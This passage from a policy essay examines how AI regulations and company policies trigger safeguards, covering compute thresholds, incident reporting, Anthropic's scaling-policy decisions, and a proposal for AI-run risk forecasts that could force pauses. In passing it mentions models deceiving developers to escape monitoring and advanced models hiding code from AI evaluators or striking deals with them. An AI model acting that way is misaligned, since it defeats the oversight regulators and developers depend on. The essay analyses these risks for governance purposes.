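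The EU's threshold also covers models that nobody meant it to cover. Developers have been increasing the computation used to train their largest models four- to sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that trained its largest model with 10^25 operations in 2023 would use between 6 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 in 2026, and a model at the EU's threshold would be small by comparison.

The other cause is computation at run time. The EU and California both count the computation used to refine a model after its first round of training, but not the computation it uses to answer. Suppose a model finds a working cyberattack in 5% of its attempts, and a program can check each one. If the attempts are independent, a user who pays for 100 of them has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one working attack, but the figure the developer gave the regulator does not change.

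The threshold is easier to update in the EU than in California. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to allow for replacing the measure itself as well as the number. Being able to replace the measure matters more here, because no number of training operations captures what happens at run time.

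Training computation is a poor proxy for capability, but this does limited damage as long as it only determines which companies must file reports. Computation is easy to check, and a high threshold exempts small developers. Computation would be a bad basis for deciding which models to ban.

### Incidents and estimates

Duties to report incidents begin only after something has happened. The deadlines are short, but the definitions matter more.

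| | Training computation | First report of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code of Practice) |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 72 hours |

In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report, only if it results in death or injury. A developer whose model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service might not have to report the theft under this part of the law until somebody was hurt. The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

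The EU also asks for forecasts. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers of the most advanced models show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it define tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities and can draw on surveys and other developers' forecasts, but developers must state their assumptions.

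However, the estimate does not trigger any safeguard. A developer who writes that it will probably reach the next tier in six months must explain why, but that date can pass without creating any new duty. Instead, the Code requires developers to set their tiers with a safety margin, to allow for tests that underestimate a model and for improvements made after the tests.

### If-then commitments

Company policies mostly follow a pattern that Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described in 2024 as "if-then commitments". A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay releasing or even developing the model if those protections are not ready. For instance, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that users couldn't get this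 help and that no one could steal the model.

Conditional commitments are appealing because people can agree on them while disagreeing about when a capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can both sign, and the skeptic expects the commitment to require nothing for decades. Mengesha and colleagues write that such commitments settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when, so tests are used to trigger action rather than to forecast. They add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

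A tripwire needs a forecast too, because a model can improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, added a margin for this. The company would test its models whenever their effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and it designed the tests to warn of dangers up to a sixfold increase away. A model that passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still need a further 1.5-fold increase to reach the danger.

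That works only if a test on today's model can show what a model with six times the effective computation would do. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had instead relied on observation and rough predictions, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). The company thought the risk was small because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

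Google DeepMind's framework sets critical capability levels, each with a lower alert threshold, and uses early-warning tests to check whether a model has reached that threshold. The threshold is meant to be low enough to trigger an alert before a model could reach the critical level between tests. If progress speeds up, the company can lower the threshold or test more often. In 2025 it reported that one version of Gemini 2.5 had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons.

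### Shown, not ruled out or expected

The three companies' frameworks set different standards for how much evidence is enough, and two of them vary the standard by danger. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Company and danger | When the stricter safeguards apply | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known biological and chemical weapons | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training | Not ruled out, in practice |
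| Anthropic: sabotage by AI systems | It is plausible that the systems could do it | Not ruled out |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | The company observes or expects progress to double in speed | Shown or expected |
| OpenAI: "high" capability | The company concludes from the evidence as a whole that a model has it | Shown on paper, not ruled out in practice |
| OpenAI: "critical" capability | A model has reached the level or is forecast to reach it | Shown or expected |
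| Google DeepMind: critical capability levels | A model reaches an alert threshold, which prompts a response plan | Shown, at an early stage |

Both companies that accept a forecast do so for the most extreme dangers their policies cover. This fits the decision rule in the previous section, since these are the cases where a late response would prevent the least harm. At its critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A company that waited for a finished model to show such a capability would have developed the model without those safeguards.

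A company's written standards are a poor guide to how strictly it applies them. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk describes a capability that a model has, but the company turned on its safeguards without definitive evidence that its model had that capability. A competitor could use the same wording and wait for proof before turning on its own safeguards.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

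When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Otherwise, including when test results were ambiguous, the company had to apply a stricter set called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

The results were ambiguous. The report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 describes one trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model scored 63%. People with a better plan may still be unable to produce a working weapon, so the trial did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, but it made it hard to argue that the model was far below it.

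Under the decision, Anthropic added filters to Claude Opus 4 that check questions and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also began paying outsiders to find ways around these filters. It tightened security around the model's weights, for example by requiring two people to approve access and limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards. The policy called for a follow-up assessment to confirm that Opus 4 didn't need stricter safeguards.

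Anthropic could do all this on the day of release because it had started early. In October 2024, seven months before, it wrote that its teams were already building the new safeguards, and described four layers: checks on who was using the model, real-time filters, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for responding quickly when someone got past these. At that point, no model had come close enough to require them. Anthropic used a forecast to decide when to build the safeguards and test results to decide when to turn them on.

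It is still hard to say whether the decision was a false alarm. Nobody showed that Opus 4 was dangerous, and the safeguards removed some of the evidence that could have settled the question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving the safeguards and gives no condition for removing them.

By early 2026 Anthropic had the same difficulty with AI research. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating that work, but wrote that confidently ruling out that it had was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 that month.

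### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

Two weeks after that report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version has two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the company has to "observe or expect".

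The acceleration has to double the pace of progress. If developers normally use three times as much computation each year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective computation grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth. Anthropic must compare the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

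On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). As Zinner notes, the two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

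Earlier versions of the filing help explain why Anthropic did not wait. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. It wrote that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". A benchmark result, for example, shows how fast research was going when the model was built, months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, so the forecast may have partly described a change that had already occurred.

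Meeting the threshold sets several company plans in motion. Anthropic intends to:

- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior, by employees or by AI systems
- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers
- examine its models' behavior systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
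- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert

Some of this had begun before November. Anthropic had announced in April that the security projects were under way, for example.

Anthropic's policy does not require a pause. It lists much stricter measures for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states, or a company's own chief executive, could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a developer that stopped alone might let less careful competitors take the lead. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, interprets the commitment at this threshold as a commitment to pursue the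 goals in the company's safety roadmap. The policy describes those goals as public targets, not "hard commitments".

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected this move away from binding promises to upset some people, and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them. The change also makes a forecast trigger easier to accept, because a company that must stop work whenever it expects a danger has a strong reason not to expect one. Anthropic had fairly little to lose by declaring this threshold met, which may be why it was willing to do so on a forecast.

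Three weeks later, Anthropic did slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it had also delayed training. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

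In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive presents these steps as first steps toward a law he would like to see, with risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve AI. The steps are not consequences of the threshold. Unlike every trigger above, the waiting period applies to each new frontier model, so nobody has to test for a capability or forecast one before it starts. Amodei wants the law to set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days, much longer than the company's own 14 days.

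### Britain and the United States

Governments have also begun to respond to the possibility that AI will soon improve itself. On November 30, the same day as Amodei's essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the call, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. His government was acting on a forecast, since no such event had occurred.

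Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because international agreements take a long time to negotiate, it makes sense to start on weaker evidence than a binding order would need. If the forecast is wrong, diplomats will have spent a year on principles that are still useful. Prime Minister Burnham was more cautious at home, indicating that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The forecast has led to a proposal and a new Cabinet committee, but it has not imposed a duty on any developer.

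The US administration prefers voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

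Trump's objection differs from John Cochrane's advice to wait and see. Someone who waits for evidence can say what evidence would justify a rule, but Trump's objection, taken literally, would apply no matter how much evidence there was. The accord also shows that someone can oppose regulation and still take forecasts seriously, since it concerns a "super intelligence" that nobody has built yet.

### Why most triggers are hybrids

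Very few of these rules rely only on observation or only on forecasts. Incident reports come closest to relying only on observation, and Anthropic's November decision to relying only on a forecast. Compute thresholds and companies' early-warning alerts fall in between, because they respond to something observed but their levels depend on a forecast.

Lawmakers and companies mostly use forecasts to decide who has to prepare and how early, and they usually wait for a test result before imposing more disruptive measures. Anthropic's filters followed this pattern, and its declaration in November mainly brought more monitoring, research and reporting, which would be useful even if the acceleration turned out smaller than expected. But under OpenAI's critical level, a forecast can also trigger demanding safeguards, at least on paper.

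California's SB 53 uses a developer's observed or planned computation, together with its revenue, to determine whether it must publish a safety framework. The developer must set out its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the framework, and must then follow it. The law therefore lets each company choose whether to act when it expects a capability or wait until tests have shown it. A company's best-known policy may not be the one that binds it. Anthropic, for example, states in its policy that it deals with the requirements of SB 53 in separate documents.

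## Writing a forecast into a rule

Under existing laws, a forecast rarely triggers anything by itself. Even the dates that developers estimate under the EU's Code of Practice create no new duties. Abaluck's June 2026 proposal would make forecasts binding by requiring AI developers to stop if the estimated chance of a disaster rose above a set level.

### How the proposal would work

A government agency, or an outside body working for it, would build several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models. They would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each system would separately estimate the probability of specific events, such as a biological disaster or AI that rapidly improves itself. The forecasts would cover the next one, three, six and 12 months and assume that developers kept to their current plans.

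The agency would display the probabilities on a dashboard and combine them into a headline figure, using a rule it had chosen in advance. If that figure passed a threshold, developers would have to pause work on more advanced models while people carried out an extensive audit. The evaluators would keep forecasting, and work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

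An evaluator built on one company's model would read a competitor's secrets, so Abaluck would run the evaluators on secure computers with no outgoing network connection. The evaluators would release only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator.

He suggests that the headline figure could be the highest of the individual risks. This would make false alarms more common as risks were added to the dashboard. If it tracked ten risks, and each forecast independently had a 2% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold in a given month, at least one would do so in 18% of months.

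### A contract for a biological disaster

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. He gives an example about a future OpenAI model.

| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without stronger biological safeguards |
| Event | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
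| Deadline | June 1, 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Role of the model | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it |

The missing safeguards would include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and checking the identity of people who ask high-risk biology questions. Most of the contract is easy to check, but the last row is hard because investigators would have to work out who started an epidemic and how much a chatbot had helped, and they might never find out.

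Abaluck writes that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action, but he leaves the probability that should trigger a pause to later analysis. The right threshold depends on the size of the harm and how much would be lost by pausing, as the decision rule for false alarms and late responses shows. A threshold of 10% would be far too high for the GPT-7 contract, because a regulator could accept an expected loss of almost 100,000 lives. Even a threshold of 0.1% would allow an expected loss of up to 1,000 lives.

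### Whether AI models can make these forecasts

Abaluck's evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark of how well AI models predict real events. He found that the best models' Brier scores had improved since July 2024. These models now appear to match the median forecaster from the general public but are still worse than superforecasters.

People answered only the July 2024 questions, so Abaluck used two older models to link the two periods. GPT-4.1 scored a fairly steady 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the six rounds that included both, which suggested that the questions in the two periods were about equally hard. The model that scores best in a round has usually been somewhat lucky, so he made a second comparison in which he chose the model from its earlier results, as a regulator would have to. Newer results are more favorable to AI, since the best bots nearly matched professional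 forecasters in summer 2026.

The evaluators would also have inside information that public forecasters lack. Abaluck would still test them first on events that happen more often than disasters, such as model releases, benchmark results and smaller biosecurity failures. They could also forecast how much a new model would speed up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made one small training program about 52 times faster, while a skilled human made it four times faster. Until the evaluators matched superforecasters, the agency would use forecasts from both groups.

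But a good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model can estimate very small probabilities. Suppose one evaluator puts the risk of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%, and no disaster happens. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. That difference is about 150 times smaller than the gap between the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the tenfold disagreement about risk could determine whether a company has to stop work.

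### When acting on a forecast makes it wrong

A teacher who warns a student of failure may prompt the student to study and pass, which makes the warning look false. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that a teacher who gives too many such warnings gets a reputation for raising false alarms. People then find it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

A legal trigger based on a forecast can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 20% if development continues and 1% if it pauses, and the law requires a pause whenever the forecast is above 10%. Any forecast above 10% then causes a pause, which makes the real risk 1%, while any other forecast lets development continue, which makes the real risk 20%.

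Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found a similar problem for a central bank that sets interest rates to keep private forecasts of inflation on target. If the target were 2% and forecasters trusted the bank to meet it, they would always predict 2%, and the bank could not learn from their predictions which interest rate it needed. In their model, if a bank follows this policy strictly, there is usually no set of expectations that would prove correct. They concluded that private forecasts can be useful but that a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

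*Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2005) warns that the better a central bank becomes at shaping expectations, the more it sees "merely its own reflection" in market prices. Morris and Shin also report that short-term interest rates began to react sharply to the weekly money figures after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve started to emphasize growth in the money supply. Over the next three years, the variance of rate movements around each announcement was more than 30 times that of the previous two years. Investors would probably watch an official AI risk forecast just as closely if the forecast could stop a company's work.

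This matters for Abaluck's plan because he wants the evaluators to consider prices on public prediction markets. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott explain in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* that bank supervisors face the same difficulty when they use share prices to decide which banks need help. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that a very low price may give regulators a reason to intervene, but investors who expect the intervention may push the price up, and then the help may not come. Bond and colleagues find that market information and a supervisor's own information complement each other, which is an argument for giving AI evaluators inside access even if they also use market prices. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) adds that a government sometimes does best to limit in advance how much it relies on prices.

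### Choosing which future to assume

A conditional forecast avoids this problem. In the example with the 10% threshold, the evaluators would estimate that the risk is 20% if development continues. The regulator could then order a pause without making that estimate wrong. Abaluck's forecasts are conditional in this way.

Central banks have learned that it matters which policy a forecast assumes. Until August 2004, the Bank of England's main inflation forecast assumed an unchanged interest rate. Woodford uses the February 2004 forecast to show the problem. With the rate held at 4%, inflation would reach the 2% target after two years and keep rising in the third. If everything went as expected, a forecast made the same way a year later would therefore put inflation above target at the two-year mark. The committee would then have a reason to raise the rate, so the original forecast assumed a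 policy that the bank was likely to abandon.

The bank then switched to the interest rates that investors expected, which already included increases later in 2004. That made the forecast more believable, but it gave the committee only one path to consider. If inflation misses the target on that path, the bank cannot tell from investors' expectations what it should do instead. Norway's central bank began publishing a forecast of its own interest rate in 2005, and Sweden's followed in 2007.

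An AI evaluator that assumes current plans will continue is in much the same position as the Bank of England before August 2004. The assumption is useful for deciding whether to intervene, but it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen, because a high forecast is likely to change the plans.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a regulator about the effect of a safeguard. Suppose GPT-7 is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and OpenAI's tests show which it is. OpenAI would release a harmless model without extra safeguards 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. A dangerous model released without them has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. One in ten models released without the safeguards would then be dangerous, so the correct forecast for Abaluck's contract is 0.5%. But if OpenAI skipped the safeguards whatever its tests showed, the risk would be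 2.5%. A regulator who took 0.5% as the risk of abolishing the safeguards would underestimate it by a factor of five.

Abaluck accepts that regulators would ideally know how each possible policy would change the risk. He still prefers the simpler forecasts because those effects would depend heavily on the details of each policy. He thinks a conditional forecast can show that some action is needed, but not which one.

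### Scoring forecasts that prevented a release

A trigger that works also prevents many of its forecasts from being checked. If the evaluators give the GPT-7 contract a high probability and the regulator blocks the release, the contract's condition is never met and nobody can score the forecast. Only forecasts low enough to allow a release can be scored. The regulator can therefore find out that an evaluator misses dangers, but only after they have caused serious harm, and it has no direct way to find out that an evaluator exaggerates them.

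Even when forecasts can be checked against outcomes, it takes many outcomes to show whether they were accurate. Suppose the evaluators give each of a series of independent releases a 2% risk of disaster. About 150 releases would have to pass without a disaster before a statistician could reject 2% as too high at the usual 5% significance level. Abaluck's tests on more frequent events are therefore essential, although an evaluator that predicts release dates well may still be bad at predicting epidemics.

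For less serious harms, a regulator could let a few randomly chosen models with high forecasts go ahead and observe the results, but no sensible regulator would do this with a model that might help kill a million people.

### When a forecast costs a company money

A developer that could lose months of work because of a high forecast has a strong reason to keep the forecast low. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share figures on how much of their research is done by AI, partly because the companies worry about how regulators would respond.

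Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train or release advanced models, and criminal charges. Fines alone would have to be very large to deter concealment. If a pause would cost a developer $3 billion and auditors had a one in five chance of finding the hidden evidence, the fine would have to exceed $15 billion.

It would be harder to punish a company that avoided creating alarming evidence, whether by skipping an experiment or, as some lawyers already advise, by keeping dangers out of its written records. Abaluck suggests that employees could reveal some of what they know through internal prediction markets, where they would have to trade with company money. But an employee who owns shares might lose more from a pause than from a bad bet.

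The AI systems could also distort the forecasts. Abaluck worries that advanced models might hide code from the evaluators or strike deals with them. He would use evaluators from several sources and keep developers from learning which ones, but he doubts that anyone can rule this out entirely.

A single threshold adds to the temptation to lower a forecast. If a forecast of 1% triggers a pause, lowering it from 1.1% to 0.9% could be worth billions of dollars to a developer, while lowering it from 0.8% to 0.6% would be worth nothing. A regulator could instead set restrictions in steps, for example by requiring extra tests at 0.3%, a limited release at 0.6% and a pause at 1%. The developer would still prefer a lower forecast, but it would usually gain less from a small change.

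### Why a regulator may not keep its promise

A trigger is a promise to act later, but the regulator may no longer want to act when the time comes. Economists call a policy time-consistent if its maker will still want to carry it out then. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why good plans are often not time-consistent.

One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there. But if people build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. Society would have been better off if the government had banned the houses at the start.

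Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation, using a simple relationship:

unemployment = normal rate − λ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

λ is how much unemployment falls for each point of unexpected inflation. Suppose it is 0.5 and the normal unemployment rate is 5%. If people expect no inflation, a central bank can cut unemployment to 3% by allowing 4% inflation. But people learn that the bank does this, and once they expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 4%. The bank can't easily go back, because if it cut inflation to zero while people still expected 4%, unemployment would rise to 7%. A bank that could bind itself to zero inflation from the start would have the same 5% unemployment and no inflation.

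Each decision the officials make in this example is the best one available at the time, but by then people have already acted on what they expected the officials to do.

An AI developer can behave like someone building on the flood plain. Suppose safeguards cost 2 to prepare, and a pause would cost an unprepared developer 10. The developer expects to save money by not preparing if it thinks the chance of the regulator ordering the pause is below 20%. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the regulator must choose between allowing a risky release and imposing a pause that hurts customers and helps foreign competitors. The regulator may well allow the release, as the developer expected.

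A regulator can also break a promise of leniency. Kydland and Prescott also describe a similar problem with patents. Once an invention exists, society benefits from letting everyone use it, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invent less. Likewise, a regulator might promise not to punish companies that report dangers honestly, then use the reports as evidence against them. It might also promise to end a pause when the forecast falls, then keep finding reasons to extend it. Developers who expected either would reveal less.

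Anthropic's move away from binding promises in February 2026 could be an example of time inconsistency, although its worry about less careful competitors may have been a good reason for it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company broke a promise because keeping it became expensive or because it learned something new.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are simple enough for the public to notice when officials break them, and difficult to change except in an emergency. They also suggested that new rules for monetary and fiscal policy take effect only after two years. That delay would work badly for AI, because time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years at the latest pace METR has estimated.

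### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that adapts to new information and that a regulator will still want to follow. In each period of their model, a developer decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot later scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and people learn which partly by using it at a larger scale and partly by waiting. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, but cares less about harms than society does or captures a larger share of the gains.

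An adaptive speed limit caps the scale of the technology in each period. The developer may not exceed the cap, and it pays nothing if it stays below. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives.

Suppose a developer can scale a technology up to a level of 10 over two years. It has a 70% chance of being good, in which case society gains 1 a year for each unit of scale. Otherwise society loses 2 a year per unit, but the developer counts only half that loss. Reaching a scale of 2 in the first year will show everyone whether the technology is good before they choose the scale for the second year.

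| Plan | Value to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Go to 2, then to 10 only if the technology is good | 6 | 7.2 |

Society prefers the second plan, but the developer prefers the first. The regulator would therefore set the cap at 2 in the first year. In the second year, it would raise the cap to 10 if the technology proved good and leave it at 2 otherwise.

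A real regulator doesn't know everything the developer has learned or exactly how much harm the developer ignores. Theorem 1 states that the adaptive speed limit still gives society the best possible guarantee, so no tax or other cap has a better worst case. The developer might know nothing more than the regulator, in which case society can do no better than if the regulator controlled the technology itself, which is worth 6 in the example. The proof shows that society does at least as well on average when the developer knows more. The developer is more willing to take risks than society, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, society would want it to go slowly too.

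Other policies can offer the same guarantee, but under Theorem 2 only the adaptive speed limit is also time-consistent, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. For instance, a regulator might add a payment for developers that scale all the way to the cap. It would later want to cancel the payment, because a developer that had privately discovered a problem would be more likely to stop early without it. The regulator doesn't need to promise to keep the speed limit, because at every point the cap is what it would choose anyway.

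Waiting can also allow time to make a technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that both results still hold when a bad technology can become good over time, even if that change is less likely at a larger scale.

But the developer in the model chooses only how fast to scale, not whether to spend money on safeguards, which was the decision that created the flood-plain problem. The model also has only one developer, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits. The regulator in the model always wants what is best for society, can measure the technology's scale and can enforce the cap. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't show that a real agency would resist lobbying or that developers would report honestly.

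Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it, and how to monitor and enforce it. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal.

A regulator would also have to choose what to limit. It can count computation or users, but capability has no agreed unit of measurement. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models is also a kind of speed limit, although its length does not change with the evidence.

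### Automatic triggers or judgment

Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams, mastered benchmarks that were supposed to last for years and gained users extremely quickly, but no single milestone led to a dramatic policy change. They say this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance. Experts also disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use milestones to organize regular assessments, without committing to a response.

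The milestones are weak evidence against automatic triggers, because no rule required a government to respond to them. Officials could use their judgment, and policy still changed little. That may have been reasonable, since a model that passes a law exam is not obviously dangerous, but it does not show that officials would respond well to a more worrying result.

A stronger objection is that thresholds are hard to choose. Compute thresholds have become outdated within a few years, and the Fed's 2020 guidance delayed its response to a kind of inflation the Fed had not planned for. An automatic pause based on a wrong forecast could do a lot of damage before anyone changed the rule.

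Officials who rely on judgment still need a threshold, but they choose it later, perhaps when a release is scheduled for the following week and the company is warning about lost jobs. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies here, because developers who expect officials to give in will prepare less, which makes it harder for officials to refuse.

Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without human help, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. The first could arrive soon. If METR's latest trend continued, time horizons would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in less than six months. A government could commit now to a formal review at that point without deciding what the review should conclude. A review is much easier to promise than a pause, but a government can also do nothing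 after holding one.

Woodford describes inflation-forecast targeting as a way to combine rules with judgment. The central bank commits to a target and a procedure, uses judgment in making its forecasts, and explains publicly how each decision fits the target. An AI law could similarly specify which forecasts the regulator must obtain and what happens by default if the risk is too high. For example, a release might have to wait 30 days unless the head of the agency published reasons for allowing it. Officials could then override a bad threshold, but having to publish their reasons would make it harder to override one without good cause. This approach would work less well when the evidence has to stay secret, as it did for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI discovered.

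## Who answers for a wrong forecast

Publishing reasons does little good unless somebody can question them. The Bank of England has had to explain its forecasts in public since 1997, including some that were badly wrong. An AI regulator that acted on forecasts would also make mistakes, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell what had gone wrong, because AI companies hold most of the evidence.

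### How the Bank of England explains itself

In the Bank of England Act 1998, Parliament made price stability the Bank's objective. Each year the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, sends the Bank a remit that includes the inflation target. The Act also requires the Bank to publish its decisions and the minutes of its meetings, as the Bank noted in its response to the Bernanke review (Bank of England, 2024).

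The Bank publishes a forecast every quarter. On the day of each decision it publishes the minutes and how each committee member voted, and it releases transcripts eight years later. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why, what the committee is doing about it and how long that will take. If inflation is still that far off three months later, the governor writes again. Members of Parliament also question the governor and other committee members at public hearings.

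Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, wrote the first open letter explaining a missed inflation target in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1%. In October 2022 inflation was 11.1%. Nobody at the Bank pays a fine or automatically loses their job over a missed target. New Zealand passed a stricter law in 1989 that let ministers dismiss the central bank's governor for inadequate performance, though they never used that power over a missed target.

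Governors write open letters in response to actual inflation, so the letters are a poor way to judge forecasts, and someone has to examine the forecasts separately. A governor may have to write a letter after an accurate forecast, because the committee chose not to counteract a temporary rise in energy prices, and may not have to write one after a bad forecast if two errors cancel out.

### The Bernanke review

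The Court of the Bank of England, its board of directors, commissioned Bernanke's review in July 2023. Bernanke and the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office interviewed people inside and outside the Bank, and he sat in on the meetings where the committee made its November 2023 decision.

The most serious problems he found were in the Bank's forecasting tools. Some important software was out of date, the main economic model had significant shortcomings, and staff were too busy producing the next forecast to maintain either. This made it hard for them to work out what would happen under different assumptions. It also made it hard to learn from errors, because it is difficult to explain why a forecast was wrong without an easy way to rerun it.

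Bernanke recommended that the Bank regularly study its large errors and publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast. A scenario might show what would happen if energy prices doubled, if the committee chose a different path for interest rates, or if it had misunderstood how wages respond to prices. Readers could then see which risks had influenced a decision. He also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its main forecast. That forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path investors expected, even when the committee disagreed with that path, and it is difficult to hold officials to a forecast if they never believed its assumptions.

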